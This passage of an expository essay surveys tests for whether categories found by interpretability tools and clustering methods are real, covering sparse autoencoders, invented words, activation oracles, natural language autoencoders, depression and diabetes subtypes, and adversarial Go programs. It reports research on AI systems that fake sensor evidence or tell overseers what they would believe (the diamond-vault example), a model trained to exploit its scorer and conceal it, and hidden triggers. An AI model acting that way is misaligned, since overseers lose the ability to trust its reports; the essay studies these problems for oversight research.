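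The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. A feature that is active only on the word "percent", for example, is easy to label accurately, but the label describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues removed this information by giving each word a new set of random numbers every time it appeared, and the labels then did little better than chance.

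They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from later layers were less tied to particular words in trained models, but stayed simple in random models. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders may find real concepts in trained models, but they object to using a high average label score as proof.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether people could use the features to edit the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. One version could still learn a good deal, because it let each direction move until its cosine with the random starting direction fell to 0.8. Even so, these tests barely separate the partly random autoencoders from ordinary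 ones, so high scores are weak evidence that the ordinary ones have found the model's own categories.

### Do labels favour familiar features?

Database labels favour familiar features, because databases contain only what people have recorded. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a protein-folding model, reports that 13.7% of the features in one autoencoder received a database label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The gap suggests that training produced features that reflect real biology. But the labelling rule counts a missing database entry against a feature, so the other 86.3% could include noise, known biology that nobody has recorded, and new categories.

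Language models have a different bias, because they can describe almost anything. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features of Biohub's model and sorted them into 14 types, such as binding sites and repeats. Biohub says its system maps features onto known biology from protein databases. If a feature grouped proteins in a new way, this system would probably give it the nearest familiar description, and readers might not realise that the description was only approximate.

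Setlur and colleagues show that a familiar label can miss differences between features. Four of their features had the same database label, for a region found in many proteins, but each was active on a different part of that region. The researchers told them apart by the local shape of the protein's backbone. Depending on the layer, shape was significantly associated with 84 to 94% of the features, while labels for whole proteins covered about 56%. Most of the associations with shape were weak, so adding shape to the labels still leaves much about the features unexplained. In a preliminary experiment, switching off some of the features changed the model's predictions about which parts of a protein touch, which is evidence that the model uses those features.

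A low label score is hard to interpret because the feature may be meaningless, or it may be a useful category that nobody has words for. Researchers who rank features by how well a label fits will see familiar features first.

They can avoid this by ranking features by what they predict and looking for a label afterwards, as Goodfire did with its nine features. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive features with no known function as possible signs of unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies a similar approach to small antibodies. Features linked to heat resistance picked out known causes and amino acids that nobody had studied for this purpose, although experts still had to interpret the features by hand.

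It is too early to call these leads new biological categories. Gujral, who studied protein models with sparse autoencoders at MIT, told MIT News that people could learn new biology by looking inside the models once they "get a lot more powerful". But biologists can test a feature before naming it, by altering the amino acids on which it is active and measuring whether the protein still works.

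## Can a model explain its own categories in words?

A language model can describe some of the categories it has learned, and another model can often act on the description. People may still misread it, because a description that a model can use doesn't necessarily make sense to a person. The newest methods, which turn internal representations directly into text, produce useful information mixed with many false statements.

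### The case for new words

Labels for sparse autoencoder features use existing words, which can make an unfamiliar feature look familiar. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words will often fail because people and machines divide up the world differently. They want researchers to invent words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

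A successful word is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful again, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. Listing every calculation in a network is too detailed in the same way. Saying that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is closer to being too general, since it hardly helps anyone predict a move. The concept also has to be just beyond what the learner already understands, which is why world champions were good students for AlphaZero's chess concepts.

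The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper claims that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary, but people can combine existing words into descriptions of any length. They accept that this may work for any concept, but reply that it would be awkward to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and that without the word "house" we couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish that we need them to understand AI. Having a new word also isn't enough for understanding, since anyone can use "gloobish" by letting a machine decide what it applies to.

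### Teaching a model one word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word it can read. The researchers added one made-up word with its own embedding. They put the word into requests for a certain kind of answer and paired each request with a reply of that kind, such as one that was a single sentence long.

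Training changed only the new embedding, making replies with the property more likely than the model's usual replies. The rest of the model stayed frozen. The researchers did this for seven properties, using 700 questions for each, and tested the words on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the difference between the usual replies and the training examples each word produced:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

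The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant. Gemma had never been given a definition, so its answer might have been invented. To check, they used plug-in evaluation, which means replacing the word with Gemma's description and seeing whether the description changes the replies in the same way. If Gemma's description is "brief", for example, they ask for brief answers and count the sentences.

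Some descriptions were single-word synonyms. Others were longer instructions, which Gemini, a stronger model, generated from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word.

| Property of the replies | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
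| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, with the clear exception of the use of "like". Gemma learned to use "like" as often as the examples did, but the description closed only 32% of the gap. Even that figure may overstate Gemma's ability to describe, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected the frequent "likes" in Gemma's answers.

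The aim is to match the examples, so a score above 100% is no better than 100%. The description for wrong answers scored above 100%, and it included a suggestion to reply with a random string of characters. That guarantees a wrong answer, but it may bear little resemblance to the wrong answers Gemma had learned from.

### "Give me a lack answer"

The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early test with the word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and took the suggestion for a failure.

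Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut the median reply of a version of Gemini from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had no access to the new embedding.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for the new word, because it looks unrelated to people but changes a model's behaviour in the same way. Both words gave Gemma's replies a terse tone that was missing when the researchers used the obvious description and asked for a "single-sentence" answer.

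Some of the other odd synonyms probably arose because the researchers started each new embedding from the embedding of an existing word. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma produced "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect on its replies. In that case the synonyms seem to reflect the starting word instead of what the embedding had learned. Plug-in evaluation helps catch this kind of mistake.

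"Lack" is harder to dismiss because it passed the test, but anyone who read it as a definition would have learned little. Plug-in evaluation measures how a model responds to a description, and a model's associations with a word can differ from ours. This is a reason to be cautious about sensible-looking descriptions too. If Gemma had produced "concise", people would probably have assumed that the word had its usual meaning.

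But "lack" is a strange word for a familiar concept, the terse answer. It may not even be a machine-only word, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might guess that it should leave things out. This would be easy to test on people. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so their agreement is also weak evidence about machines in general.

All seven properties in the table have ordinary names. Another new word came closer to naming a machine-derived category. It referred to replies that a stronger Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference reply, and nobody had described what such replies were like. When the request contained this word, 67% of Gemma's replies had the property, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. So a word can give a model control over a category that another model defines, but explaining that category to a person is a further step.

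### The diamond in the vault

Plug-in evaluation needs some behaviour to measure, but people often want to know what a model represents about the world even when this doesn't show in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is difficult to train a model to report it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, uses the video so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. The system looks for plans whose predicted video people would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's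 internal representations and answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?"

People provide the correct answers for training, using simple cases where they can be confident. But two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The first, a direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The second, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that answer.

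| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Yes | No | Yes |

No amount of training on the first two kinds of case can separate the reporters, because both give the same answers. Adding the third kind makes training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and a fake video fools them in 10, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990. The problem resembles Goodman's riddle, since "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" fit the correctly labelled examples equally well.

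Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the most natural way to answer would be to translate what the predictor already represents, and they don't claim that training would produce the simulator instead. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a believable way to fail. Adding cameras might work for a while, but a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool them all.

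The diamond example is easy in one respect, because everybody understands what it means for a diamond to be missing. If the predictor used a category people had no concept of, they couldn't give correct answers even for simple cases.

### Asking a second model

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about internal representations, also called activations. They inserted a representation from one model into the input of a copy of that model, along with a question in English. The copy, or oracle, learned from about a million examples. These included questions about instructions the first model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the ones the representation came from.

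The researchers checked the oracles on models trained to withhold specific information, so that they knew what the representations contained. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a different word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method of examining a model's internals. In another test, it recovered a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

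These results are better than those of the alternatives, but many of the answers are still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often guess when it has little information. Its stated confidence doesn't help readers spot these guesses, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that this confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the oracle's own activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where a representation contains a concept that the oracle can't put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent.

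A correct answer may come from the second model's own knowledge rather than from the representation. If the representation comes from a text about the United States and someone asks which currency the country uses, the second model can answer "the dollar" once it has worked out what the text was about. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions of this type. With Llama 3, the better method and a model that saw only the text were each right 64% of the time. With another model, reading the text worked better, by 68% to 61%.

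Li and colleagues then taught a model about imaginary people with made-up countries, foods and games. Neither method recovered any of these facts. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the second model, the methods produced matching answers 12 to 50% of the time, depending on the question, even though the first model's representations couldn't have contained those answers.

Broader training seems to help. In a similar test with imaginary people but real foods and sports, Karvonen and colleagues got about 14% of the answers right for three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. So some information gets through, although made-up attributes would be a harder test.

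Some researchers have found that models explain their own representations better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage comes from how the models are built rather than from introspection. A model already works with representations in its own format, whereas a different model has to learn to read them.

### From numbers to words and back

An oracle answers questions, so someone has to think of the right one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need questions. One model, the verbaliser, writes a few short paragraphs about a representation. Another, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training aims to reduce the average of

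‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original representation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The finished systems explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the representations, on the same scale as R² in the bowel cancer study.

Nobody marks the descriptions during this training, so the verbaliser gets no direct reward for saying what a person would believe. Human ideas enter earlier. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on descriptions by Claude, which had read each text and guessed what a model would be thinking about. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from moving too far from that starting point. This makes it more likely to use familiar concepts, as is also the case when a language model labels the features of a sparse autoencoder.

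In one of several tests of whether the descriptions were faithful, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 finish a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a representation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own representation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in about half its attempts, which suggests that the description reflected a real plan.

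They also checked whether the verbaliser and the reconstructor were using a private code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The descriptions also mostly agreed with the features from a sparse autoencoder, though the features were usually less specific.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

Many of the details are still wrong. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading were correct 64% of the time when they concerned its theme, but only 28% of the time for particular people or things and 24% for finer details.

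Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four systems that Anthropic had released for other models. Between 76 and 93% of the claims in the systems' descriptions contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

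Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain how both can be true. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a representation, but the description can still be false. For example, a verbaliser could write "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats. If the reconstructor has learned the swap, it can rebuild every representation from these false descriptions. Translating the descriptions into French wouldn't expose the swap, because the French word for "cats" would lead to the same representation. The tests for a private code therefore rule out codes that depend on wording, but not codes that depend on meaning.

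*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which a system started with false descriptions written by Claude and was then trained normally. The resulting system explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% after a normal start, even though 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Even after the normal start, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of their success, since a system that started with descriptions of only the last word reached 67%. The experiment used one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

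The training can also fail to reward a true description. Lek and colleagues imagine a representation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor must guess a point at distance 1 from the centre, and its average squared error is 2 wherever it guesses. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out the last two points, but the average squared error over the first two is still 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by including the word. Under the standard method, Lek and colleagues found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The increase was smaller when Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward information like "horizontal".

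A person who relies on these descriptions needs to tell a true one from a similar false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this by using the reconstructor to choose between two descriptions. It chose the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by a single false claim, it chose the right one just 60.2% of the time, on a sample of 35. The standard error is 6.7 points, so the margin over 50% could easily be chance.

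That test has a weakness, because Denamganaï took the verbaliser's own description as the true one. That description probably contained false claims too, given the error rates that other researchers have found. Comparing only claims that people can check against the conversation avoids part of the difficulty with the diamond. Denamganaï points out that judging whether a claim about a model's plans or intentions is true would require solving that problem.

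### Descriptions as leads

Unreliable descriptions can still help people decide what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model used it, and sometimes before the user's message gave any obvious hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with answers in the original language.

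The researchers advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, since true claims recur more often. They also tested the method on a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent investigating this model found the hidden motive more often when it had the descriptions, and could do so without seeing the training data.

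The method may miss some categories altogether. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might be unable to describe the trigger in words, even though other tools could detect it in the representations. The description would leave the trigger out, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that anything was missing.

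## How can a real category be told from an accident of data or method?

Researchers can run tests that an accidental category would probably fail. A model's label or description is only a reason to investigate, and even clear clusters may reflect chance, the scanner or the clustering method. No single test catches all of these problems. For example, one set of diabetes subgroups reappeared in patients from several countries but predicted less than measurements doctors already had.

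### Four clusters from eight numbers

Many clustering methods return groups whether or not the data contain any. The numbers 1 to 8 are evenly spaced, so they have no natural groups, but k-means can still divide them into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. This reduces the total squared distance to the centres from 42 to 10, so the two groups seem to explain 76% of the variation.

To choose the number of groups, researchers often use the Calinski–Harabasz (CH) index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them:

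CH = [(T − W) / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of groups, and T is the value of W when everything is in one group.

| Groups | W | CH |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 16.4 |

The index peaks at four, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there are four types of number.

A null model guards against finding groups in data that have none. Researchers generate many artificial datasets without groups, run the same procedure on each, and count how often the best score is at least as high as the one from the real data. If this happens in 45 datasets out of 100, the real score is no evidence of groups.

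### Four biotypes of depression

Doctors diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients may have only one symptom in common. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues looked for types of depression in brain scans instead, in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2016). They measured how closely activity in 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 connections for each person. In 220 patients, they found one combination of connections that was associated with loss of pleasure and another that was associated with anxiety. They clustered the patients by their scores on the two combinations and found four groups, which they called biotypes. The biotypes predicted who would respond to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that uses magnetic pulses to change brain activity.

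In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, anxiety or both. The CH index peaked at three groups. But when they clustered artificial data drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution, they often got an index at least as high (P = 0.45). A second measure of how well the groups separated gave P = 0.19. Their data therefore provided no good evidence of separate groups. The original study hadn't included this test.

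Part of the problem arose before the clustering. Dinga and colleagues started with 37,675 connections and, as in the original method, kept those that correlated best with symptoms in the same patients, 150 in all. The next step finds weights for the connections and the symptoms that make the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. With nearly as many connections as people, it can almost always find weights that give a strong correlation, much as a straight line can pass through any two points.

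The two strongest correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. When Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients, they got correlations just as high. In patients left out of the fitting, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07. Leaving out a single patient could also noticeably change which patients were clustered together.

The Dutch study wasn't an exact replication, because the original patients had treatment-resistant depression, while about 30% of the Dutch patients weren't depressed when scanned. Drysdale and colleagues also had some evidence from new patients. They assigned 92 of them to biotypes using only their scans, and these patients had symptoms similar to those of their biotype's original members.

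Dinga and colleagues accept that this points to a real link between brain connections and symptoms, but a link can exist without distinct types. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, yet people don't fall into four kinds of body.

### Depression subtypes up to 2026

Later studies have dealt better with overfitting, or fitting the accidents of one sample, than with whether separate types exist. In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (2024), members of the original team studied 328 patients at a single site, using a version of the method that limits the weights. They found three links between brain connections and symptoms that held in people left out of the fitting. They also clustered the patients into four subtypes, but argued that continuous scores and subtypes each have advantages.

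In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 41 measures of six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety, rather than searching through thousands of connections. They found six biotypes among 801 patients, and this result passed the type of test that Dinga and colleagues had proposed (P = 0.016).

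The groups still overlapped heavily. Tozzi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette index, which for each patient is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of the patient's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A patient with a = 9 and b = 10 scores 0.1. The average for the six biotypes was 0.065, so a typical patient was barely closer to their own group than to the next one.

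Patients may still not fall into separate groups even if the data pass the test. A low P value is evidence against a single bell-shaped cloud, but patients could vary continuously in some other pattern, such as one with a long tail.

*Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) reported two subtypes among 1,590 patients. Several brain networks were more active than normal in one subtype and less active in the other. Two other clustering methods gave almost the same division, and it stayed stable across repeated random samples of the patients. But we might also see this agreement and stability if the methods were cutting a continuous range near the middle. The nearly equal group sizes, 802 and 788, would fit such a cut. A clustering method would also reliably split the numbers 1 to 8 between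 4 and 5, although the gap there is no wider than any other.

Zheng and colleagues then analysed a separate collection of 1,248 patients and again found two subtypes. However, subtype 1 had unusually high activity in parts of the occipital and temporal lobes, at the back and sides of the brain, in the first collection and unusually low activity there in the second. The second analysis therefore doesn't establish that the same two subtypes exist in both collections.

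Other researchers have reported different numbers of subtypes. *Two subtypes of major depressive disorder are identified* reports two based on the brain's grey matter, and this division did pass a significance test for clusters. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (March 2026) reports three subtypes in each of two datasets. *Parsing Clinical and Neurobiological Sources of Heterogeneity in Depression* (2025) reports two stable subtypes, but only among people whose depression was causing acute impairment.

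These studies measured different things, so their numbers don't have to agree. Still, after almost a decade of work, the evidence that scans reflect something about symptoms is much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of types.

Forcing a continuous range into types can also harm patients. Dinga and colleagues imagine a patient near the border between two biotypes, whose predicted chance of responding to treatment could fall from 80% to 20% because of a tiny change in their scan.

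### Five kinds of diabetes

In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues divided 8,980 Swedish adults with diabetes into five subgroups. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a review from November 2025, describes the measurements they used. They put patients with a certain antibody in one group, severe autoimmune diabetes. They then used k-means clustering to divide the rest into four groups by age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, and estimates of how much insulin the patients made and how well their bodies responded to it. These four groups were severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

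Researchers have since found similar groups elsewhere, though not always five. *Factors Associated with Risk of Diabetic Complications in Novel Cluster-Based Diabetes Subgroups* reports five in Japan. *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes* reports five in Ghana, but 73% of the patients were in the obesity-related group. *Clinical characteristics and complication risks in data‐driven clusters* describes four groups in China, only some of which match the Swedish ones. *Clinical variable-based cluster analysis identifies novel subgroups* reports three among 687 Chinese, Malay and Indian patients with recent diabetes.

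Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, found the same five groups in a large drug trial. They don't find this surprising, because measurements like weight and insulin resistance probably go together in similar ways in most patients. But only 58% of the trial's patients were assigned to the same group when the researchers used the Swedish cluster centres instead of centres calculated from the trial.

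Dennis and colleagues then asked whether the groups were better than the ordinary measurements used to form them. The table gives R², the share of variation explained.

| What they predicted | Subgroups | Ordinary measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening of blood sugar | 8% | 9% (age at diagnosis) |
| Time to chronic kidney disease | 1% | 18% (kidney function at the start) |
| Response to metformin | 15% | 35% (age, sex, BMI and blood sugar) |
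| Response to sulfonylureas | 20% | 33% (the same four) |
| Response to thiazolidinediones | 17% | 32% (the same four) |

Grouping can lose information. Suppose four patients diagnosed at 40, 50, 60 and 70 get worse by 4, 3, 2 and 1 units a year. Age predicts these rates perfectly. If we divide the patients into a younger and an older pair and predict each pair's average, we get 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and R² falls from 100% to 80%.

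Dennis and colleagues also used a second trial to test both approaches as ways of choosing a drug. Patients who happened to receive a drug that suited their subgroup had blood sugar 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years than patients who didn't. When the researchers instead used the four ordinary measurements to match drugs to patients, the difference was 3.9 mmol/mol.

The comparison has limits. Dennis and colleagues used different measurements for different outcomes, whereas a doctor could use one subgroup to consider several outcomes. They also excluded patients with existing kidney disease, whom the Swedish study had included. The 2025 review reports that numerous studies support the subgroups and their links with complications. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a subgroup can recur and be linked with complications without improving on the measurements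 that define it.

Some forms of diabetes do fall into separate types. Dennis and colleagues point to those caused by a change in a single gene, where a genetic test can identify the type and different types need different treatments. For most other patients, the five groups look more like convenient regions of a continuous range.

### The hospital in the X-ray

A category can predict well and still reflect where the data came from. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. On new X-rays from the same two places, the network ranked a patient with pneumonia above a patient without pneumonia about 93% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana University, the figure fell to about 82%.

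About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the hospital was a powerful clue. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than all the others, without looking at the lungs, would have scored about 86%. The researchers also showed that a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the small metal markers that staff use to show left and right. The pneumonia network had probably learned to use such signs, though differences between the patients may also have contributed to the drop.

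Testing on new patients from the same hospitals wouldn't expose this, because the same clue would still work. *Autism subtypes identified using cross-species functional connectivity analyses*, from May 2026, shows how hard it is to get an independent test. The researchers searched for subtypes separately in 744 people with autism and in another 196. Both sets came from the same 38 data collections, and the researchers matched them for how much people moved in the scanner. Matching makes the comparison fair, but movement or a particular scanner could still have created the subtypes in both sets.

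Researchers can instead try to subtract the differences between sites, but this may also remove real effects. In the Dutch depression study, patients from one source had milder depression than the other patients. Correcting for the source would also remove any brain differences that came from the severity of their depression.

A better check is to train on data from all the hospitals but one, then test on the one left out. When Zheng and colleagues did this, their brain features predicted responses to medication with some success but failed to predict responses to magnetic stimulation. The tumour adipose feature did better on this kind of test. Researchers found it in Austrian patients, and it predicted survival in Italian ones.

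Signs of the hospital may still be useful, like other artefacts, as long as nobody mistakes them for signs of disease.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

Standard tests, even on new data, contain mostly ordinary cases. To find unusual ones, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could beat the new program.

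In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacking program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

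A strong human player would have seen that the ring was in danger. KataGo must have had some way to evaluate whether stones were safe, because it could hardly have beaten professionals without one. But its evaluations matched the human concept of a safe group only in the kinds of position that usually come up. Nobody could have detected the difference from its record of wins, just as nobody can tell green from grue by the emeralds examined so far.

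In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. One was to include ring positions in training, as KataGo's developer had begun to do in late 2022. This stopped the original attack, but a new attacking program used a bigger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo.

Another repair trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds, each against an improved attacker. This defender learned to beat the attackers it had met, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81% of games. The new attacker won only 4% when the defender examined eight times as many positions per move, but the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even against a much deeper search.

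The third was to build a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was the cause. The new program lost 78% of its games against a modified version of the first attacker.

People find the various rings about equally easy to handle because they see them as versions of the same shape. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs, even after training on many examples, fail to represent this shape, which amateurs learn easily. The programs seem to have learned particular rings instead.

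The attacks weaken the case for inferring sound concepts from superhuman results, but they don't discredit everything KataGo has learned. Its judgements may be excellent in normal games, and players can still learn from them. A failed attack would be weak evidence that a system's concepts are sound, since enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

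### Changing the supposed cause

A category can predict an outcome without tracking what causes it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but moving its needle won't bring rain. Researchers can test for a cause by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Stanford Medicine (2024) describes an attempt to do this with one of the six biotypes from Tozzi and colleagues. In this "cognitive" biotype, a circuit that people use to control their thoughts and actions works poorly. Researchers gave 43 veterans with depression 30 daily sessions of magnetic stimulation aimed at that circuit. The 26 veterans with the cognitive biotype recovered normal connections in the circuit and did better on tests of cognitive control.

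We would expect this if the circuit helped cause their difficulties. But people chosen for an unusually low measurement tend to score closer to average the next time, even without treatment, and people often improve on a test by repeating it. A stronger experiment would randomly assign veterans with this biotype to real or fake stimulation.

According to HealthDay, a newer trial compared two ways of aiming magnetic stimulation in 40 patients. For half of them, doctors used each patient's brain scan to find the spot most closely connected to a known depression circuit. For the other half, they chose the spot by measuring the scalp. BBRF's *Accelerated TMS Guided by Individualized fMRI Connectivity Targeting Outperformed Conventional Targeting* (2026) reports that the scan-guided treatment worked better. This supports the idea that the circuit matters in depression, but it provides little evidence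 about biotypes, because doctors didn't sort patients into types to aim the treatment.

The diabetes trials provide a larger test, in which researchers had assigned the drugs at random. In the insulin-resistant group, blood sugar fell most on thiazolidinediones, which make the body respond better to insulin. The total reduction over three years was 19.2 mmol/mol, compared with 16.1 on metformin and 15.3 on sulfonylureas. In the age-related group, sulfonylureas worked best. The subgroups therefore reflect differences that matter for treatment.

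Even so, the four ordinary measurements were a better guide to which drug to give. An experiment can show that insulin resistance matters without showing that insulin-resistant patients are a separate kind. Some depression researchers now work without sorting patients into kinds. UC Irvine's *A new era of precision depression treatment* describes algorithms that combine brain scans, cognitive tests and clinical information to predict how each patient will respond to a particular antidepressant.

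### What each test can and can't rule out

| Test | What passing it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with data that have no groups | The clusters are no clearer than the method would find by chance | The data may vary continuously in a pattern that the null model doesn't cover |
| Repeat with some people left out | The result depends on a few individuals | The method may be cutting a continuous range in the same place each time |
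| Predict for people who played no part in finding the category | The link with the outcome was an accident of the first sample | Both samples may share an artefact |
| Compare with existing measurements | The category adds nothing to prediction | The category may still not correspond to a separate kind or a cause |
| Move to a new hospital or scanner | The category depends on signs of the original source | The same artefact may occur in the new place |
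| Search for hostile or unusual cases | The category fails in ways that this search could find | A different search may find other failures |
| Change the supposed cause | The link with the outcome is only a correlation | The cause may vary by degrees, without separate groups |

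## Is it reasonable to rely on a category that nobody understands?

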